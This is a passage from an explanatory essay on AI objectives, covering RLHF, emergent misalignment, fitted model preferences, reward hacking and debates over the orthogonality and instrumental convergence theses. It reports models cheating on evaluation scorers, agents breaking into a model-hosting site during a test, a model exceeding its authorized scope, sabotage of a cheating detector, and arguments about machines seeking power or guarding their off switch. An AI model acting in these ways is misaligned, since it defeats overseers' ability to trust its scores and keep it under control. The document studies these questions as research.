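Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, changed this in three stages. They first trained GPT-3 to imitate answers that people had written to sample instructions. They then used people's rankings of answers to train a second network, the reward model, to score answers. The reward model treats people as Boltzmann-rational with *β* equal to 1, so a lead of 2 points corresponds to an 88% chance that a person will prefer the higher-scoring answer. Finally, they used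 reinforcement learning to train the language model to score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the version that imitated people. The last two stages are called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Levine notes that developers have since added more stages, including training meant to shape a model's personality and reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding tasks.

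The user's instruction is therefore only one of three things people can mean by the model's objective. The *instructed goal* can change with every message, while the *training objective* is the score that training raised, and it stays the same. The model's *dispositions* are what it tends to do as a result of training, including when an instruction is vague or absent. If the raters usually preferred praise, a student who asked for an honest opinion of an essay might get flattery.

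### What competence at many goals requires

Brooks held that a machine could act intelligently without an internal model, because the world is its own best model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) shows a limit to this by proving that any agent that does well enough at a wide range of multi-step goals has learned an accurate model of its environment, in the sense that one can work out the model from the agent's policy.

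Richens and colleagues assume an environment with finitely many states, which the agent can observe fully, and at least two actions. The agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of moving between states never change. A goal is a sequence of conditions to meet in order, such as having the key and then being through the door, or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of conditions in its longest sequence. The agent does not act at random, and for every goal up to some depth *n*, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. They do not assume that the agent satisfies the axioms of expected-utility theory.

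Let *P* be the probability that a given action in a given state leads to some other state. Someone who can only give the agent goals and see what it would do can estimate *P* with an error of at most

√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))].

The method is like offering the agent bets. Suppose a sticky door opens on 70% of pushes. An experimenter gives the agent a goal that it can meet in two ways: press a red button and then have the door open at most *k* times in ten pushes, or press a blue button and then have it open more than *k* times. When *k* is 6, blue is the better choice, because the door has a 65% chance of opening at least seven times. When *k* is 7, red is better, because the door has a 62% chance of opening at most seven times. An agent that switches from blue to red between 6 and 7 shows that its policy reflects an opening rate of about 70%.

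A less reliable agent reveals as much if it can handle longer goals. If *P* is 0.5, the behavior of an agent that always does as well as possible on goals up to depth 51 determines *P* to within 0.1. So does the behavior of an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one on goals up to depth 501. Rare events are an exception, since an agent can do well without learning much about them.

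The theorem does not apply to agents whose goals concern only the next step. Richens and colleagues proved that even a perfect agent of this kind need not reveal anything about the probabilities. They also tested their method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The trained agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the method's average error was low and shrank as the agent learned to handle longer goals.

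In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) removed two of the assumptions, extending the theorem to environments that the agent can only partly observe and to agents that randomize their choices. Such agents must have a δ below one half, and the model recoverable from them is less accurate.

These results are consistent with the behavior of Brooks's robots, since each robot had one job and did not have to take new goals. They show only that an agent's policy contains the information in a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. A model of the environment is useful for any goal in that environment, so training on many goals gives a system knowledge that would also serve goals its trainers never chose, including bad ones. The theorem cannot be used to predict which goals a trained system will pursue, because it assumes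 an agent that pursues whatever goal it receives.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, found that training a model on one kind of task can change what it does elsewhere. Developers could avoid this if the objective were a completely free input. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

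On eight such questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, and some said that AI should enslave people. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. The researchers also trained a model on the same flawed code, but had the user say it was for a computer security class. That model showed almost none of the effect, so the flawed code alone does not explain it. The first model seems to have learned something from supplying bad code to a person who had not asked for it.

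The effect can also pass from one model to another. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the insecure code and had it generate number sequences. They removed every sequence containing a number with bad associations, such as 666 or 187, the section of the California penal code on murder. Training another model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned.

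However, the effect is less uniform than the phrase "broadly misaligned" suggests:

- *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found that the less a question resembles the fine-tuning data, the less misaligned the model's answers to it become.
- Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found large differences between questions. A model's internal activations on a question before the fine-tuning partly predicted how aligned its answers would be afterwards.
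- *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) cites a finding that in two families of open models, Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5, insecure code has this effect only on the versions specialized for coding.

The measurements are also fragile. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) object that many studies of emergent misalignment use about 50 questions, and some fewer than ten. Another language model usually judges the answers. When Gupta and colleagues rescored the same answers with different judges and slightly different cut-offs, the share counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

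They also fine-tuned a small Llama model on harmless but unusual material. After training on unpopular aesthetic preferences, 5.9% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned, and after training on toilet humour and similar themes, 4.5% did. Some of what researchers call emergent misalignment may therefore be a general weakening of a model's earlier safety training, which any unusual data could cause, rather than a new aim. The models and judges differ, so one cannot simply subtract these rates from the 20% for GPT-4o. General weakening is also a poor fit for Betley and colleagues' comparison with the security class, since both models trained on the same code.

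The criticism weakens the claim that such models have acquired an evil goal or character, but it does not support the idea that the objective is a free input. If a few thousand examples about unpopular tastes can change how a model answers unrelated questions, developers cannot assume that training on one task affects only that task.

### Do language models have preferences of their own?

Fine-tuning can give a model dispositions that nobody asked for, and ordinary training might too. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for such dispositions by asking 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes. The 500 outcomes included "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". The models had to answer "A" or "B", and they were given each question with the options in both orders.

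They then fitted a utility function to the answers. Each outcome *x* has a bell curve of possible utilities with mean μ(*x*) and variance σ²(*x*), and the model chooses *x* over *y* with probability

Φ([μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)] / √[σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)]),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model chooses the outcome with the higher mean 84% of the time.

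Such a function fitted larger models better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed the kind of cycle that a money pump exploits, whereas tossing a coin for each pair would produce cycles in 25% of triples. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average utility of its outcomes. Asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

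Some of the fitted preferences were disturbing. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Compared with smaller models, larger models also gave lower rankings to futures in which their strongest preferences had been reversed, but the researchers did not find that the models actively resisted such changes.

The researchers derived the trade in lives from curves fitted to GPT-4o's choices between outcomes with different numbers of people; the model never made the trade itself. They asked which state of the world it would prefer, without spelling out what would happen to the people in the other option. Preferring to hear one piece of good news over another is different from being willing to let one group die to save the other.

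Some of the consistency also comes from the format of the questions. A model that must answer "A" or "B" cannot express a preferential gap like the one between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. *Mind the Gap* (2026) gave 24 models two more options, "equal preference" and "depends". When asked to state their preferences, the models chose one of these in 48% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. Forced choices are therefore poor evidence that a model's preferences are complete, though this does not explain why cycles are rare.

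The bigger question is whether these preferences guide any behaviour besides answering questions about preferences. Abel and Ho treat a goal as something that combines with knowledge of the world to guide behaviour. Psychologists test for such goals in rats by moving the water in a maze. A rat that soon stops running to the old place was probably after the water, while one that keeps going there is probably following a habit.

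Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, devised a similar test for seven language models. They first repeated the forced choices, and the fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and to translate from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. In one version, the model had ranked that outcome highly, and in the other, it had ranked it low. Three other models judged the results without being told which version had produced them.

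| Difference between the two prompts | Version judged | How often it won |
|---|---|---|
| Prize the model ranked high or low | High-ranked prize | 51.2% |
| With or without an appeal to make an effort | With the appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | "World-class" | 61.2% |
| Prize that funds something harmful, or no stated prize | Harmful prize | 40.5% |

The figure for high-ranked prizes is indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better work when told to, and did worse work for a harmful cause, but their own rankings made no measurable difference. This is strong evidence against treating the fitted utilities as motives in general. It does not cover every kind of behaviour, and Zhou and Ackerman cite earlier work in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) cites another study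 that found only moderate coherence between what models say they prefer and what they choose.

### Does reward become the goal?

Developers might expect a model's dispositions to match its training objective, so that a system trained to earn reward would want reward. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued against this in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). In a common form of reinforcement learning, the algorithm changes the network's parameters θ after an action *a* in situation *s* by

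α × *r* × ∇<sub>θ</sub> log π(*a* | *s*).

The gradient ∇<sub>θ</sub> log π(*a* | *s*) is the direction of parameter change that makes the action more likely, α is a fixed step size, and *r* is the reward. The reward determines how far the parameters move, but the network need not represent or care about it. If the warehouse robot shelves a parcel and earns a reward, the algorithm strengthens whatever led it to shelve the parcel. If the robot has never rewired the counter, the algorithm has never strengthened rewiring, even though rewiring would earn more. By definition, the reward maximizers that theorists compare with value learners choose actions for the sake of reward. A trained policy may have come to care about parcels, or may just have formed a habit of shelving them.

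Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the far right of the level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent often ran past it to the far right. It had acquired a goal, or something like one, that differed from the reward but had coincided with it during training. They call this goal misgeneralization.

More recent models sometimes do appear to pursue the score. In June 2025 METR, an organization that tests AI systems, reported that OpenAI's model o3 had cheated on some of its tasks, for instance by finding the scoring program's stored answer when it was supposed to compute the answer itself. o3 cheated in about 30% of attempts at one set of AI research tasks, where it could see how the scoring worked, but in under 1% of attempts at a broader set of software tasks.

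A much more serious case followed in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. METR concluded in an account published in August that the agents' main motive seemed to be to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. Levine adds that hundreds of agents had been given the goal of hacking the site by another AI agent, not by a person, and had adopted it. An agent that takes its objective from text can take it from anyone who writes the text, unless training or another safeguard prevents this.

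These cases do not refute Turner's argument, which was only that reward need not become the goal. They do count against assuming that trained models are indifferent to how they are scored. But pursuing a high score is not quite the same as pursuing reward, because an evaluation normally doesn't update the model, so a high score reinforces nothing. A model that cheats in an evaluation is more likely acting on something it learned in training, such as a tendency to treat whatever the scorer checks as the real task.

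A model's dispositions can also override limits in its instructions. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the public release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. Press reports linked the decision to concerns about deception and to internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope. Such reports cannot show which part of the model's training caused this behavior.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, traced one such disposition to a model's training. The researchers gave the model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks where those methods worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave elsewhere. When they asked it to help write a program to detect cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

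They then repeated the training with prompts that told the model cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still learned to cheat, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The scoring rewarded the same cheating in both cases, so the difference came from what the instructions said about it.

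## From neutrality about ends to the orthogonality thesis

Training can give a language model dispositions that nobody chose. The orthogonality thesis goes much further, claiming that a system at more or less any level of intelligence could have more or less any final goal. The usual argument for it starts from the neutrality of the rational-agent model:

1. An agent's intelligence is its skill at choosing means to its ends.
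2. This definition does not mention any particular ends.
3. There is therefore no contradiction in describing a highly intelligent agent with any given final goal, such as owning every teaspoon in the world.
4. Some agent designs leave a free place for the objective, so people could build such an agent.
5. Which goals future systems will actually have depends on who builds them and how.

Step 1 is a decision about how to use a word, and someone who thinks intelligence includes good judgment about ends will reject it.

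Step 3 follows from the first two, but it establishes very little. The definition of a beetle does not mention size, so an elephant-sized beetle is not a contradiction in terms. It still could not live, because the small tubes that carry oxygen into a beetle could not supply so large a body. Similarly, how minds work might tie high intelligence to certain ends, even though the definition does not.

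Step 4 needs a design whose objective can be set freely and which could be highly intelligent. The route planner's objective can be set freely, but the planner understands nothing. AIXI would be extremely capable with a wide range of objectives, but nobody can build it. Language models exist and take instructions, but instructions do not fully control them. Step 5 does not follow from the other steps. Predicting which goals future systems will have requires further premises about developers, their methods and the pressures on them.

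### Three versions of the thesis

People who discuss the orthogonality thesis may have any of three claims in mind.

| Version | Claim about a superintelligent teaspoon collector | What would refute the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | Such an agent could exist | A reason why nothing could have both that goal and that much intelligence |
| Buildability | People able to build a superintelligence could build this one at reasonable cost | Evidence that this goal would make the job far harder |
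| Likelihood | The training methods people actually use could well produce goals this strange | Evidence that those methods reliably produce other goals |

An agent that is possible in principle might be too expensive to build, and developers might never build one they could afford. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that writers on AI risk defend the possibility version of the thesis but then rely on a stronger claim, which makes hostile AI seem more probable than their argument warrants. This criticism is fair to anyone who uses a definition of intelligence to support a forecast.

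### Bostrom's statement

Bostrom (2012) gave the thesis its name and standard wording in *The Superintelligent Will*. He describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". On a graph with intelligence along one axis and final goals along the other, every point would represent a possible agent. By "intelligence" he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. His examples of possible final goals include counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and making as many paperclips as possible.

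Bostrom adds some caveats:

- A very unintelligent system may not have enough memory for a complex goal.
- For a goal to belong to an agent at all, it may have to be part of how the agent makes decisions, which also takes processing power.
- An intelligent agent with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom also says in a footnote that the orthogonality thesis concerns what is logically possible, and does not imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence an arbitrary goal or one that respects people. Elsewhere in the paper, he says that a superintelligence that valued only the digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one with human values. That claim is about how hard such systems are to build, so it needs support beyond the thesis itself.

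Hume's theory of motivation would help the thesis. If beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire, no discovery could by itself give a superintelligence a new goal. But Bostrom argues that the thesis does not depend on Hume. Even if some beliefs do motivate people by themselves, it could still be true in any of three ways:

- An agent might have some other desire strong enough to override those beliefs.
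- An agent might become extremely intelligent without acquiring them.
- Someone might build a system so unlike a person that it had nothing resembling beliefs and desires, yet could pursue any given goal very effectively.

Bostrom makes a similar point about rationality. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. Parfit considered this irrational. Bostrom can accept that judgment, because the man could still be an excellent planner, for example by booking all his dental work for Tuesdays.

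These replies show that refuting Hume would not be enough to refute the thesis, but they do not establish that any of the three possibilities is real. A philosopher who thinks that moral knowledge always prevails in a sufficiently intelligent mind would deny the first two.

### Armstrong's constructions

In *General purpose intelligence*, Armstrong tries to show how such agents could come about. He first concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally. For example, an agent could not function if its goal took five planets' worth of material to describe, or if it needed twenty years to check what the goal was. He therefore excludes unworkably complex goals and goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, and claims that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other final goal. He does not claim that an agent's goals can change freely over time.

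Armstrong's argument for possibility starts with AIXI, which would work for any measurable goal that someone converted into a reward. Since AIXI cannot exist, he imagines a similar agent with unlimited resources that tries to design a machine for our world with the same goal. If the agent would succeed, such a machine is possible. But the agent could succeed only if such a machine can exist, so the argument assumes most of what is in dispute.

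The argument is more useful for showing what a sceptic has to believe. The sceptic must hold that, for some goal, a society with a million years, huge resources and every incentive could not build an efficient machine that pursued it. The sceptic must also hold that no form of training or evolution could produce one, and that the society could not achieve the goal by its own efforts. The last claim is especially hard to accept. If a powerful being threatened to destroy humanity unless people made teaspoons, they would presumably make a great many, though they would do so to survive and not because teaspoons were their final goal.

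Armstrong tries to close this gap by putting the threat and the threatened worker into one machine. A simple program would count the teaspoons and erase the rest of the machine if there were too few. The rest, the worker, would be an intelligent agent whose overriding goal was to survive. The whole machine would work hard at getting teaspoons, but the worker would also have a reason to tamper with the counter, as the reward-maximizing warehouse robot did. Armstrong expects that a humanlike worker would soon adopt the imposed goal as its own, as hostages sometimes come to side with their captors, but this is a guess about the worker's psychology.

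He has simpler suggestions for machines at the human level. Human goals already range from those of saints to those of serial killers, and a digital copy of someone's brain would presumably share that person's goals. Developers could then use rewards to push those goals further. They could also build an "anti-agent" whose only aim was to frustrate somebody else.

His best argument that orthogonality holds for superintelligence concerns oracles, machines that accurately answer questions about the world. Suppose a human-level agent wants teaspoons and is considering three plans. The oracle predicts that the plans will yield 1,000, 40,000 and 2 million teaspoons, so the agent chooses the third. An agent that wanted as few teaspoons as possible could use the same answers to choose the first. Together, the agent and the oracle act like a superintelligence with whatever goal the agent has. Someone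 who rejects orthogonality must therefore explain why nobody could build an oracle, or why its answers would be useful for only some goals. The argument assumes that the oracle answers honestly and has no goals of its own that would affect its answers.

Armstrong also considers the opposite view, that all the superintelligences people could design would end up with one of a few goals. For this to be true, every builder with other goals would have to try and fail to prevent it, including those who saw it coming. He acknowledges that this argument is weaker against the claim that designers could not give a superintelligence certain kinds of goal.

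The abstract of an earlier draft of *General purpose intelligence* said that if people can build human-level AI, they can build it "with any goal". The final version says "an extremely broad spectrum of goals", and adds that its arguments do not prove the thesis for agents that people could build. Armstrong says little about cost, and he expects developers to aim at a narrow range of goals using particular methods. His arguments make the possibility version of the thesis hard to deny and give some support to the claim that people could build such agents, but they are not evidence about what training will produce.

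### Why arbitrary ends might be dangerous

Bostrom argues that even a machine whose only final goal was to calculate the digits of pi might be harmful, because some instrumental goals are useful for almost any final goal. He calls this the instrumental convergence thesis, and it builds on work by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. An agent is more likely to achieve its final goal, whatever that is, if it keeps running, keeps the same goal, can think better and has more resources. The pi calculator could produce more digits with more computers, and people might switch it off or use the electricity themselves. It might cooperate with them only while it depended on them.

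Tarsney (2025) tests the part of this idea that concerns power in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* To represent ignorance about an agent's final goals, he gives it a random utility function that does not favour any outcome in advance. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. One action lets the agent choose between two of them later, while another leads to the third. There is a 2/3 probability that the agent's favourite outcome is among the first two, so it will probably take the action that preserves its choice.

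Tarsney concludes that the claim that agents tend to seek power by default has some truth but may not predict much. We cannot always tell which of two actions gives an agent more power without knowing something about its goals. For instance, a fortune and a high political office are both useful, but which is more useful depends on what the agent wants. The prediction is more informative if the agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, since an agent that could bring about any outcome it liked could not do better, whatever its utility function.

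His model assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility, although he doubts the arguments that advanced agents must do so. Developers also do not choose goals at random, so a tendency across random goals may not appear in the systems they train. Other philosophers are more sceptical. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* challenges the use of instrumental convergence in arguments about AI risk. Tarsney reports that J. Dmitri Gallow accepts some convergent instrumental goals but does not count power-seeking among them.

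### Does the definition assume the conclusion?

One objection is that the orthogonality thesis is true only because its defenders define intelligence as skill at choosing means to an end. Wright and Sparks, for example, reject that definition.

Armstrong replies that one could say "efficiency" instead of "intelligence", and that a superintelligent teaspoon collector would be just as dangerous whichever word we used.

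This answers the complaint about wording, but it also means that the definition cannot be evidence that such a machine is possible. The objection therefore shows that no claim about real machines follows from step 3 by definition alone. It does not affect the oracle argument, which concerns what a very good predictor could do, whatever it is called.

### Müller and Cannon on two senses of intelligence

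Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the thesis for intelligence in this narrow, instrumental sense but deny that it supports the usual argument about AI risk. As they reconstruct it, the argument has two premises, that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They think the premise about control requires general intelligence, which includes all the mental abilities people have, while the premise about goals is true only of instrumental intelligence. If so, the conclusion that superintelligent AI threatens humanity's existence does not follow.

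Müller and Cannon imagine a superintelligent program whose goal is to win at Go. Writers on AI risk suppose such a program could work out that it cannot win if someone switches it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why it could not also realize that some things matter more than winning at Go. They argue that people can step back from a game and ask whether they should be playing it, so a machine that surpassed people at everything should be able to do the same.

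Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, agrees that a very intelligent machine could consider whether killing everyone is bad. But considering a claim does not mean concluding that it is true. The machine can also consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, and its intelligence will lead it to answer no. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", the machine will reject the claim that killing everyone is bad, other things being equal. It may accept the claim if "bad" means "causes more suffering", but not care that the claim is true.

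He makes a similar point about a machine that reflects on whether to keep maximizing paperclips. Like the self-modifying agents in Hibbard's proof, it would judge any new goal by the one it already has, so it would usually refuse to switch to protecting ecosystems. But it would switch if, for instance, a more powerful machine promised to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips in return and threatened to destroy every paperclip otherwise.

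Häggström's reply shows that the Go program's reflection does not stop at an arbitrary point. A burglar who wants to open a window can study locks, law and even psychology without ever asking whether he should steal. Looking more widely for means is different from questioning the end. Even when people do question their ends, they do not always change them for the better.

However, the reply assumes that the machine has one definite final goal, which it uses to judge every alternative. People do not seem to reason this way, and trained systems may not either. Müller and Cannon's objection is therefore strongest against the likelihood version. Future systems that acquire general abilities by learning from people might also acquire a human habit of revising their goals. Müller and Cannon still accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage.

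### Would a superintelligence discover the right ends?

*Superintelligence 9*, a discussion of Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence*, describes a different objection, which it calls the motivating belief objection. If certain true beliefs motivate anyone who holds them, and greater intelligence brings more true beliefs, then a superintelligence must have certain goals and cannot have others. The objection is especially strong when combined with moral realism, the view that there are moral facts for an intelligent being to discover.

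Häggström points out that moral realism is not enough. Three things have to be true:

- There are objective moral facts.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what they are.
- Any such agent that learns them must act on them.

He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". If someone gave the first claim a 50% chance, the second a 50% chance if the first is true, and the third a 50% chance if the first two are true, they would give the combination only a 12.5% chance.

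If the combination holds, the possibility version is false for immoral goals. Häggström admits that his reply to Müller and Cannon would then largely fail, because he assumed that an intelligent agent could have a stable final goal of any kind. Bostrom replies, without denying moral facts, that an agent might be superb at prediction and planning but lack whatever faculty people use to understand those facts. To predict people well, the agent would have to know what they believe about right and wrong, but it would not have to share those beliefs, just as a historian can understand a religion without believing in it.

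Even if every superintelligence became moral, people might not be safe. Häggström recalls that Bostrom considered whether the true morality might be to maximize pleasure. If so, a superintelligence might try to turn all available matter, including people, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom suggested a compromise that would set aside one galaxy, such as the Milky Way, for people.

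The philosopher Steve Petersen offers an argument that relies less on moral facts. His *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016) responds to the worry that human-friendly goals are too abstract to program in advance. He argues that if a superintelligence must learn complex final goals, it will in effect have to reason about its own goals, and it will see that there is no sharp line between one agent's goals and another's. He concludes that its reasoning could therefore turn out to be ethical.

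Petersen's argument does not threaten the possibility version, because a machine with a simple goal such as collecting teaspoons need not learn it in this way. The argument bears more on machines like value learners, but a value learner with a bad evidence rule can still learn the wrong goals. The lack of a sharp line also does not require equal concern for everyone. A person may accept that no exact point separates relatives from strangers and still care much more about her sister than about a ninth cousin.

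*The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* quotes an objection by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson to what he calls the practical version of the thesis. He says that anyone who accepts it cannot regard education and knowledge as means of moral improvement. Armstrong notes that the morals of eminent scientists have varied enormously, from the humanitarian Darwin to Ted Kaczynski, the mathematician who became a terrorist. Such cases show that intelligence does not guarantee good ends, though the two may still be related among people. Education may well improve people who already care somewhat about others, but that would be evidence about the likelihood version only for machines that start out with similar concerns.

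### Can a final goal stay fixed?

Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, examines the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses together. Besides moral realism, he considers self-referential goals, a challenge from the physicist Max Tegmark, and the messiness of human motivation. He finds the criticisms "far from conclusive" but recommends caution about predictions based on the two theses.

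Some self-referential goals are counterexamples to the thesis as literally stated. One of Armstrong's examples is an agent that wants to prove a particular mathematical statement about the agent it would be if it were more intelligent. By Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, that more intelligent agent could not prove the statement, so becoming more intelligent would not help. These goals are so specialized that excluding them barely weakens the thesis.

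Tegmark (2014), in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, asks what would happen if a machine built to get as many human souls as possible into heaven discovered that there are no souls. Its goal would no longer refer to anything, and nothing in the goal itself would determine what should replace it. Bostrom allows that an agent may have to translate its goal when its picture of the world changes. A goal about teaspoons would probably survive most discoveries in physics, while a goal about human welfare might need a lot of translation. Tegmark's challenge therefore counts mainly against the assumption that builders can choose a goal once and expect a machine to keep it as its intelligence grows.

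People fit the framework awkwardly because they often do not know what their final goals are, or whether they have any. Bostrom gives the example of someone who decides to have a child, expecting to love the child for its own sake later, although she does not particularly value it yet. In the interview *Häggström on AI Motivations and Risk* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2019), Häggström also discusses problems with the distinction between instrumental and final goals. A man might first want money to support his family and end up wanting it for its own sake.

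In his 2021 reply to Müller and Cannon, Häggström credits Armstrong with a helpful way to picture the alternatives, in which an AI system's goals change as it learns and reflects, and eventually settle. Under the orthogonality thesis, they could settle almost anywhere, whereas if moral truth compels every intelligent agent, they can settle in only one place. There might also be several places where goals can settle, each attracting systems that start near it. Two systems with slightly different early training could then end up with very different goals, though neither could keep an arbitrary goal permanently. Armstrong's restricted thesis leaves this possibility open, since it concerns which agents can exist and not where their goals will settle.

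### Values in evolved and trained intelligence

Heylighen (2026) objects in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, an August preprint, that the thesis rests on a misunderstanding of how intelligence works. He argues that decision theory simply assumes that knowledge and values are independent. In living things they evolved together, because perception and learning developed to serve survival. A bitter taste, for example, is both a prediction that a berry may be poisonous and a reason to spit it out.

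Heylighen thinks that any intelligence needs values to tell it what is relevant. Even chess has far too many lines of play to examine, and the real world offers many more possibilities. AI researchers use the term "frame problem" for the difficulty of knowing what to ignore. He argues that a machine that judged everything by a single utility function would be overwhelmed. Language models avoid this by learning from human writing which continuations are plausible, and so absorb human values along with knowledge. He says there is no chance that a language model asked to design a paperclip factory would suggest using human flesh as a raw material.

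The argument about relevance counts against a machine that examines every possibility, but a machine with a single goal need not do that. AlphaZero, whose only objective was winning, learned to play chess far better than any person by playing against itself. It also learned which moves were worth considering. Heylighen objects that such shortcuts are usually specific to one kind of problem, and nobody has shown that a machine with one simple goal could learn them for the whole world. This is a reason to doubt that such a machine could be built. But the values that guide attention need not be humane. Evolution also produced wasps whose young eat living caterpillars, and their senses are as well suited to their ends as human senses are.

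His argument is strongest against the likelihood version. A language model learns about people and their values from the same texts, so a superintelligence developed from such a model might be more likely to have roughly human goals than to have the sole goal of calculating digits of pi. This also undermines Bostrom's suggestion that the pi calculator would be easier to build. A short goal is easy to write into a program that takes an explicit goal, but nobody knows how to train a language model to pursue only that goal.

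Heylighen goes too far in saying that the thesis does not apply to language models. Human writing contains cruelty and fraud as well as kindness, and further training can change which of these a model imitates, as the insecure-code experiment with GPT-4o showed. He also argues that AI systems will not seek power because, unlike animals, they did not evolve to compete for resources. This removes one possible cause of power-seeking, but instrumental convergence can give a system a reason to seek power without an evolved drive, just as it gave the coffee-fetching robot a reason to guard its off switch.
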